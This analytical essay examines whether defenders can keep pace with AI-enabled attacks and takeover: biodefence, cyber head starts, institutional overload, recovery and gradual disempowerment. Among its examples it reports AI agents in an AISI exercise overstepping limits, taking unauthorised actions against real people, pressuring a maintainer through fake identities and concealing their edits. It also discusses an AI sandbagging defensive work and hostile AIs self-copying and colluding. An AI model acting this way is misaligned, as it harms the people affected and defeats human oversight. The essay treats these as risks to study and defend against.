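In biology, designing a countermeasure can take less time than testing and manufacturing it. Researchers published the genome of the virus behind Covid-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but mass vaccination began only in December. AI could shorten the design stage further without making trials or manufacturing much faster. It may also help attackers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, although AI advice was of little use to the novices in the laboratory trial.

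Defenders against disease have an advantage over software companies because they don't have to stop every infection. An outbreak dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, relies on this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, instant detection of infections by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, which he says would stop even measles.

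Measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people per case when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would only just be enough at the upper end. Achieving that reduction also requires nearly universal adoption, because much of the benefit comes from covering the last part of the population, as with the last part of the border wall. If each measure reached only half of all transmission, independently of the others, the total reduction would be about threefold, and each measles case would still infect at least four people.

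Persuasion is the hardest case, because a software update can't make people less susceptible to it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) notes that people can make fake videos with widely available tools, while defences require organisations to work together and keep adapting to new tricks. Buterin suggests giving everyone an AI adviser that runs on their own device and acts only in their interest, so that they would have expert help against a manipulative AI. He admits that getting everyone to use one would be very difficult, but thinks that protecting politicians, officials and key employees might be enough if their decisions matter most.

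### Whether one defeat is enough

If attackers can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. Barten and Martin call this the single domain theorem. It differs from defence in depth, where an attacker has to get through every layer. If there are five routes to takeover and the defence against each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

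As stated, the theorem is true almost by definition, because a domain "sufficient for takeover" is one where winning means taking over. The disagreement is about which domains are sufficient. An AI that controlled the internet would still have to keep people from retaking it, and RAND's researchers found that even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors. But winning in one domain might make it easier to win in another, for example if hackers switched off the sensors that detect disease.

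Barten and Martin add that AI defenders would have to obey the law, while a hostile AI could steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto other people's computers. A private security company generally can't enter servers that don't belong to its clients. Police can act only within their territory and only after someone has broken a law, and an army that acts abroad may start a war. These limits are a handicap against an AI that moves quickly. But lawful defenders can openly ask for money, staff and government cooperation, whereas a hostile AI would have to get most of its help by deception.

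### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Buterin was replying to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In its darker ending, a coalition of AI systems releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today, even though it has AI curing cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

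Buterin doesn't claim that humans would win such a war easily. A high chance that an attack would even partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had much to lose. In software, he expects defenders to win eventually, because developers with excellent tools could find every important flaw before releasing a program. In May 2026 he argued that AI would make formal verification more practical, according to Bankless' *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of flaws without finding them one by one. A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and Buterin accepts that misunderstandings of what people want will still cause flaws.

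His argument requires that local authorities outside the AI's control run physical security, that the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and that it doesn't control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He thinks all three conditions are achievable, but needing them means the single domain argument is partly right, since an AI that succeeded at hacking or persuasion could defeat the biological defences too.

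Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that preparation could foil any particular plan of attack if a rival company had a trustworthy AI to build the defences. He doubts that such a rival would exist. In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody learns how to make AI loyal until it is too late, and the leading AI uses its position to weaken competitors. He thinks even a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could find a plan the friendly one had missed or sabotage its work. In the same discussion, Abram Demski pointed out that if the best AIs belonged to one hostile coalition, people would be relying on that coalition to invent defences against itself.

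The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months matters less if a takeover requires factories and other infrastructure that take years to build. He also suggested that developers could catch an AI that deliberately held back by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects, asking human experts separately, and becoming suspicious if the AI left out a good idea. Kokotajlo answered that managers who trusted their AI would accept its excuses. Both may be right about different companies, because the test works only if someone in charge is willing to act on it.

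Buterin himself writes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree more about who will have capable AI, and whether those people can trust it, than about what sensors and filters can do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if all AI systems improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, but if that rate rises as they improve, a small lead turns into a large one.

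People may also fail to build defences in time. In Kokotajlo's discussion, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before it became a problem. One example proves little, but it shows that a useful defence can be missing even when the technology to attempt it is available.

### Cheaper defence and the wider balance

Cheaper defences do not always make the world safer. The Course Correct, a newsletter that criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", argues in a 2026 essay that each combination of attacker, defender and objective has its own offence-defence balance, so there is no single balance to shift.

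The essay illustrates this with imaginary countries. Countryland would have to spend three times as much to attack Nationplace as Nationplace would spend to defend itself, and six times as much to defend itself as Nationplace would spend to attack. Countryland is at a disadvantage in both cases, but defence is twice as expensive for it as offence, so it has a reason to strike first. Building walls that cut its defence costs to match Nationplace's attack costs would remove that reason. But the walls would also stop disease from spreading back to a third country, Stateground, which has biological weapons and had never used them for fear of this. Stateground would then have more reason to attack Countryland.

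Few real walls would keep out a pandemic, so the example is somewhat contrived. But missile defences raise a similar problem, because a state that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, reach a related conclusion using a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, partly because they then need so many weapons to deter attacks. If offence is dominant, a small shift towards defence could therefore leave both states worse off.

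This criticism applies most directly to states, which can be attackers as well as defenders. It mostly shouldn't apply to vaccines and secure software, which don't threaten anyone. It is more serious for drones, surveillance and automated weapons, which an AI could take over and use itself. Buterin draws much the same distinction in recommending that people "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. Kokotajlo replies that armour isn't always feasible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would be impractical.

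### Why most targets have been safe

Most people and companies fall far short of the nearly complete coverage these models call for, yet most have escaped serious harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the economics of crime. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Criminals who attack in bulk need methods that are profitable on average, so many weaknesses go unused.

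Herley develops the point in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Some attacks, such as a standard fraudulent email, cost almost the same whether they reach a thousand people or a million. Others require work on each victim, so the attacker must look for people who visibly own something unusually valuable. If a tailored attack takes $1,000 of an expert's time and succeeds 5% of the time, it is profitable only when a success yields more than $20,000. If AI does the same work for $10, that threshold falls to $200.

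*Offense at Scale* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, calls the old protection "attacker scarcity". It gives the example of a software firm with 50 employees. Expert hackers have ignored the firm because they had better things to do, so its defences may never have faced a serious test. AI can change this by doing only the steps that used to require a rare specialist, because an ordinary criminal can handle the rest. Irregular has a commercial interest in such warnings, but the reasoning follows from Herley's distinction.

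In the flaw model, many small organisations are still near the top of the table, where neither side has looked very hard for flaws, because attackers are scarce. A major software company might already have good enough tools that further investment favours it, while the same tools make the 50-person firm less safe because criminals start using them before the firm does. Across society, the balance could shift towards defenders on average while many members become easier to attack.

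The loss of scarcity may matter more for takeover than we would expect from the crime figures. Florêncio and Herley's attackers want a profit from each campaign, and an AI seeking control might not. The small firm may have nothing worth stealing, but the AI could still use the firm's computers to run copies of itself and its email accounts to help deceive a larger customer. But the AI would have a limited budget, so expensive attacks would leave it less to spend elsewhere.

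Defenders can limit what attackers gain from each successful attack. Irregular recommends designing systems so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest, and using AI to keep such controls in place as software changes. There is also some evidence that defenders were already improving. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes a project in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that found substantial improvements in software vulnerabilities and in how organisations defend themselves. But it also suggests that tougher defences may leave fewer but fiercer attackers, which is worrying if AI can then increase their numbers.

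### A head start of four to seven months

Defenders would benefit most from powerful AI if they had it before attackers did. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can choose who uses it first, so it could let software makers and hospitals look for flaws in their own systems before anyone else has access. The Course Correct mentions OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense, which aims to favour defenders in biology by speeding up their work.

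The head start lasts until attackers have something equally good. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, set the clearest deadline. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports later results for another open model, Kimi K3, that fit the same pattern.

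A few months can make a large difference to how many flaws defenders repair. Suppose they start with a list of flaws that a new model has found, and every two months they repair half of those that remain. After four months, 25% are still open, and after six months, 12.5%. Cutting the time from ten months to seven nearly triples the share still open, from 3% to 9%. Giving defenders access two months before a model's public release would halve the share still open. This assumes that defenders use the time. The small firms that have relied on attackers being scarce are the least likely to have anyone free to do so.

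Once the open model arrives, attackers can use it at a much lower cost, and they can easily get around its safeguards because nobody controls access, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains. Nobody can recall it either, so AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". But open models also help defenders who can't afford the best closed ones or don't want to depend on the companies that make them. Buterin argues that opposing open models becomes riskier if safety requires that no single actor get far ahead, and Kokotajlo agrees.

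The lag also protects only against outsiders. It gives banks and hospitals time to prepare for criminals with downloaded models, but not for a hostile AI that escapes from the company that made it. Hugging Face had no head start because most of the agents that attacked it ran on an unreleased model.

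## How institutions perform under many simultaneous attacks

A head start helps an organisation only if it has staff free to use it. Most institutions employ about as many people as their ordinary work requires. Detectives, judges, emergency doctors and software maintainers can each handle only a few cases at a time, so an institution that copes well with any single attack may fail when many arrive together, even if none of the attacks is especially sophisticated.

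### Small increases in work and long delays

Suppose a fraud investigator takes one working day on average to deal with a case. Cases arrive at random and wait their turn. Let S be the average handling time and ρ the load, meaning the rate at which cases arrive divided by the rate at which the investigator can close them. In the simplest standard model, where most cases are short and a few are very long, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

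S / (1 − ρ)

provided that ρ is less than one. The table also gives results for ten investigators who share one queue.

| Load | Average time with one investigator | Average time with ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days | 1.0 days |
| 80% | 5 days | 1.2 days |
| 95% | 20 days | 2.7 days |
| 99% | 100 days | 10.6 days |

Raising a lone investigator's load from 80% to 95% of capacity adds only 19% more cases, but each case then takes four times as long to finish, because the investigator has so little spare time to catch up after a busy week. Ten investigators do much better, since one difficult case holds up only one of them. But neither arrangement can keep up with a load above 100%. At 110%, the lone investigator's backlog grows by one case every ten days for as long as the overload lasts.

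Institutions with more cases than they can handle usually drop some, spend less time on each one or turn people away, as hospitals do when they send patients with minor injuries home. This works well if staff can tell which cases matter. An attacker can make that difficult by sending many false alarms that look urgent. Even if staff dismiss every false alarm, checking them can delay the investigation of a real attack.

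Defenders can benefit from the same arithmetic. If an AI assistant lets the investigator at 95% load work 19% faster, the average time falls from 20 days to about four. A modest speedup can therefore greatly shorten delays at an institution close to its limit, provided that the number of attacks doesn't rise by as much.

### When offenders notice the overload

The public policy scholar Mark Kleiman argued in his 2009 book *When Brute Force Fails* that overstretched enforcement also leads to more crime. When more people break the law, the same police force can punish a smaller share of them, which makes breaking the law more attractive.

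In a hypothetical town with 100 potential offenders, the police can punish ten a month. An offence brings in $1,000 and a punishment costs the offender $3,000, so crime pays when the chance of punishment is below one in three. If 20 people offend, each has a 50% chance of being punished, and they soon give up. If 40 offend, the chance is 25%, so others join in until all 100 are offending and the chance is only 10%. The tipping point is 30 offenders. A brief surge past that point can leave crime high long after the cause of the surge has gone, with no change in the police force or the law.

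Kleiman proposed concentrating enforcement instead of spreading it evenly. The police could warn ten particular offenders that they would certainly be punished for their next offence. If those ten stopped, the police would have the capacity to warn another ten. A Hawaiian programme called HOPE applied similar ideas to people on probation, jailing them promptly but briefly for each violation. Violations fell sharply in Hawaii, but a later trial at four sites in other states found little benefit, so it's unclear how well the method works elsewhere.

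AI could push a society past such a tipping point by letting each criminal run many frauds at once. It is less clear whether a hostile AI would respond to Kleiman's warnings, because nobody can fine it and losing a few copies might not matter to it. But it could still benefit from ordinary crime that kept investigators busy.

### The flood of reports at curl

Software maintainers have already experienced an overload of this kind. A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that phones, cars, televisions and servers contain perhaps 30 billion copies of it. Starting in 2019, the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws.

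*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the curl project was receiving about two security reports a week. Around 20% were "AI slop", chatbot text about problems that did not exist, and only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities. According to LWN, Stenberg tried a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February 2026.

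The bad reports then gave way to good ones. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to March. daily.dev's summary of the post gives a confirmation rate of about 15–16% and reports the same trend at the Linux kernel, Firefox and other large projects. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, which Stenberg put at double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

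The workload grew even though a larger share of the reports were genuine. The rate of real vulnerabilities rose from one every ten weeks (5% of two reports a week) to about one a week (15% of seven). A real flaw also takes more work than a false alarm, because someone has to write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg, who already worked 50-hour weeks, spent almost all his time on reports and worried about his colleagues' health.

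In July 2026 the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team rested and returned to neglected work, and paying customers still received support. But people could still find flaws during the closure, and he could not yet say whether attackers had gained anything. In October he announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities. The team brought it forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw, which is rare for curl.

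As far as anyone knows, these reporters were not attacking curl. Most wanted to help, earn money or build a reputation, and fixing each flaw they found made the program safer. AI tools had also led to between 200 and 300 corrections in under a year. The overload was partly a result of this useful work. But if well-meaning people can take up nearly all of a lead developer's time, someone who wanted to exhaust the team could presumably do so too.

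### The maintainer who refused

Attackers can also try to get something past a busy person. In July 2026 Britain's AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents went beyond the exercise, taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

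In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found no resulting harm, but AISI concluded that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

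One refusal shows that a person can resist this kind of pressure from a 2026 model, but it is very weak evidence of how often people will. If maintainers gave in to 95% of such attempts, a single attempt would still fail one time in twenty. An attacker who tried hundreds of maintainers would probably succeed with at least one, even if they refused 99% of the time. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so the incident is better evidence of such an agent's capabilities than of its goals.

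An earlier case ended differently. In 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained that the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, was too slow. He gave more responsibility to a helpful contributor, who in 2024 hid code in the software that would let attackers break into computers running it. An engineer discovered it because his logins were taking half a second too long. The attackers, who were presumably human, spent more than two years on this one project. AI agents could make the same effort on thousands of projects at once, and many of those projects would have maintainers as tired as Stenberg.

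### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on AI capability act on the first two steps, and societal adaptation acts on the other three. Avoidance makes dangerous use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage if it does.

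A company facing fraudulent emails, for example, can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private, defend against others by training employees to recognise them, and limit the damage by restricting access to sensitive files. If each measure halved the remaining expected damage, the three together would cut it to an eighth. Avoidance also reduces the workload of a busy institution. If it is running at 95% of capacity, preventing one case in six would reduce that to about 80%.

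Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Boards, ministries and armies rely on AI to make decisions | Avoidance: restrict automation in high-stakes work until a system has proved trustworthy, as with trials of new medicines |
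| Initial harm | AI makes high-stakes decisions that nobody effectively oversees | Defence: require human approval, audit decisions before acting on them, protect whistleblowers |
| Wider effects | Harmful decisions accumulate, and society may lose control altogether | Remedy: remove harmful AI decision-makers, much as competition authorities break up companies, and share reports of incidents |

Human review is vulnerable to the overload it is supposed to control. An official who can properly check 50 decisions a day can't properly check 500, and may approve them all. Correcting a mistake later requires an authority that can still act. If its staff can't investigate without AI, or if removing the AI system would stop hospitals and freight, the authority may have the legal power to remove the system but be unable to use it. Preventing mistakes therefore matters more here than with fraudulent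 emails, where a company can recover from one.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. These steps take time. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi's shorter essay, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of cars kept rising. Seat belts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped, but they came after decades of growing traffic, and societies may not have decades to adapt to AI.

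### Lessons from civil defence and terrorism

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) looks for quicker methods in how the United States prepared for nuclear war and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for terrorism. He expects frequent AI accidents of ordinary size and sets aside cases as bad as human extinction. His advice is relevant to takeover mainly because the same preparations would be useful in a larger emergency.

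Preparation has to happen at every level. Civil defence planners encouraged households to manage on their own for a few days, which freed emergency services for people who couldn't. Households today might similarly keep a bank account that no AI agent can access. Local officials need to know in advance whether they have the authority to disconnect a data centre, and whether anyone can identify the harmful system inside it without cutting off every other customer.

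After 2001 the government asked the public to report suspicious behaviour, and Jackson proposes something similar for AI, though he accepts that such reports had limited accuracy. The new reports would also have to wait for review, so without enough staff to sort them, the scheme could reproduce curl's problem on a national scale.

Firms may also underinvest in protection because they depend on one another. Suppose protection costs a firm $1 million and saves it $3 million, but only if all ten of its business partners also protect themselves, because a failure at any of them would spread to it. If each partner has an independent 90% chance of protecting itself, the expected saving is $1.05 million, barely more than the cost. At 80%, the expected saving is only $0.32 million, so a sensible firm would not buy protection. After 2001, researchers proposed that businesses work together to solve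 this problem. A government could also require protection or make careless firms pay for the damage they spread.

Jackson offers a more selfish reason to invest in resilience. If a country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $98 billion to accidents and misuse, cutting the losses by 5% raises its net gain from $2 billion to $6.9 billion. A country that adopted AI later but handled accidents better could eventually overtake the leader. This incentive applies much more strongly to ordinary accidents than to takeover, because being slightly more resilient than a neighbour doesn't benefit a country if both lose control.

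### Getting systems running again

Some attacks will succeed whatever anyone does, and the outcome depends on how quickly people can restore what was lost. Jackson recommends keeping the ability to run power, water and communications without AI, even though this costs money every year and brings no benefit in a normal year. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A fully automated company might lack both the controls and the trained staff.

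Backups fail in a similar way if they are too closely connected to what they protect. In 2017 the malware NotPetya wiped most of the computers of the shipping company Maersk. About 150 of the company's servers held copies of the same account data, but they were all connected, so the malware destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, where a power cut happened to have disconnected the server. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its systems in about ten days. Backups that share a connection are another case of common-cause failure, and an offline copy protects against it. The offline copy has to be older than the intrusion, or restoring it will also restore the intruder's access.

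Restarting a power grid is harder than restoring files, because most power stations need electricity to start. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators began with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power and with electricity from France and Morocco, then reconnected the grid piece by piece. Restoring Spain's transmission network took about 16 hours. The blackout was an accident, and the neighbouring grids were still working. An attack that also brought down those grids would force operators to restart without outside electricity.

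Systems that depend on each other can also block each other's recovery. Engineers need telephones to coordinate restarting the power grid, and telephone masts need electricity. If the masts have batteries for six hours and the restart takes sixteen, the engineers lose contact before they have finished. Radios with their own power supply solve this problem cheaply, but only if someone notices it before the blackout.

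Jackson takes his account of cascades from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another too fast for anyone to isolate the failed part. Universities are complex too, but a failure in one department rarely spreads, since there is time to spare and other ways to get things done. If each failed organisation causes r others to fail on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

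1 / (1 − r)

failures, as long as r is below one. The formula has the same shape as the one for queues. With r at 0.5 the total is two, at 0.8 it is five and at 0.9 it is ten. Measures that reduce r from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore halve the damage, even if they do nothing to prevent the first failure. If r is above one, failures can keep spreading until few organisations are left to fail.

Jackson's example of a failure that spread is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Many of them needed repair in person. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about a thousand years of full-time work. Thousands of technicians could finish that in weeks, but only if they weren't busy with another emergency. An attacker who caused several such failures in a row could keep the repair crews overloaded. This would lower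 society's resistance to whatever came next, though it would not itself amount to takeover.

### Losing influence without being attacked

All of these defences assume that institutions act in the interests of the people they serve. An AI that already works inside an institution would not need to overload it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI ever plotted against them.

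Their argument starts from why institutions serve people. Some reasons are explicit, such as votes and customers' choices, and others come from the institutions' need for people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they educate people, grant them rights and avoid provoking a revolt. Even a dictator needs police officers who obey orders, and they may refuse to shoot at a crowd. If AI does this work more cheaply, these reasons disappear one after another.

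Competition would drive the replacement of humans by AI. If AI-run firms start with 1% of an industry and grow by 30% a year, while firms that keep humans in charge grow by 5%, the AI-run firms will have half the industry in about 22 years. This can happen without any manager deciding that humans should lose influence. States face similar pressure from rival states.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another moves the problem instead of solving it. If the government taxed AI companies and shared the money out, for example, citizens who once funded the state would depend on it, and the state would have less reason to listen to them. They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need little from their citizens and often give them little say. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence governments and public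 opinion.

This route requires less capability than a sudden takeover, in which an AI would have to overcome people trying to stop it and would need secrecy, coordination and probably some decisive advantage over human experts. In a gradual takeover, each system only has to be better value than the employee it replaces. The million professional-level copies could do that while each did exactly what its owner asked. In the inequality between attacking power (P) and resistance (R), P can stay small because growing dependence lowers R.

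Gradual disempowerment requires a broader range of AI capabilities than hacking does, because institutions stop needing people only when AI can do nearly everything people do, including policing, fighting and repairing power lines. If people remained essential for even a tenth of the work, those who did it could strike. A capability limit on robots or on practical skills might therefore prevent gradual disempowerment for a long time, but it could also hide the danger. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so people could see no problem until they had little bargaining power left.

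### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also contain unions, parties, churches and angry crowds, which react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. People who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect to lose their livelihoods to AI may force a ban, or start a conflict, years before any machine could replace them. He concludes that AI's future is likely to branch, reverse or change suddenly instead of moving steadily towards disempowerment.

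This is a good reason to doubt any smooth projection, including the 22 years in the example. It is a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because resistance can fail and a frightened government might respond by automating its police. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They think it would be hard because economic, cultural and political pressures would all push in the same direction, but they don't show that it would be impossible.

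The claim that institutions serve people mainly because they need those people also has exceptions. Norway has enormous oil revenues but remains one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work and rarely threaten to revolt, yet politicians court them because they vote. Laws and habits can evidently outlast the needs that helped create them. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among working people who expect to retire one day. We don't yet know whether democracy can survive when the state needs hardly anyone, because no country has been in that position.

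Another objection is that people would own the AI systems. If every system did what its owner wanted, owners could ask their systems how to protect human influence and tell them to do it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the drift could continue while each system follows its instructions, much as a traffic jam can form while every driver is heading where they want to go. Better advice might help people organise, but it can't make a company give up an advantage that its rivals will keep. That takes an enforceable agreement, which people are most able to obtain while institutions still need them.

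*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many systems and having no single defining event. Control might therefore end up with a few human owners or with nobody in particular, and neither outcome would be an AI takeover.

### When rival AIs keep one another in check

Competition among AIs drives gradual disempowerment, but it is also a common reason for hope. If many AI systems serve different owners, each has a reason to stop the others from seizing power, as rival states have often done.

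European history supports both views. In 1839 the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, largely because none of them wanted another to control it, and the arrangement lasted 75 years. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance of power among themselves by dividing up all of Poland. The rivals checked one another in both cases, but this protected the weaker country only when they couldn't agree on how to share it.

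How much influence humans keep among rival AI blocs depends on the number and size of the blocs. Suppose power works like votes, and every decision needs a majority. If two AI blocs hold 45% each and humans hold 10%, neither bloc can beat the other without human support, so humans have far more influence than their share suggests. If three blocs hold 30% each, any two of them have a majority without the humans. If one bloc grows to 55%, it has a majority alone. Even in the first case, humans lose their influence as soon as the two blocs make a deal. Copies of the same model might do that easily, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without anyone asking them to.

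Rival AIs are most likely to protect people when they are roughly equal in strength, are too different to collude easily, and need something humans control, such as electricity, legal ownership or permission to operate. It helps even more if some of them reliably act for the public. Otherwise, as Carlsmith warned, humans may lose out to all of them even if no single AI rules the rest. Rival AIs would also share some interests. A company's AI has good reason to expose a rival's fraud, but not to object when both companies stop needing employees.
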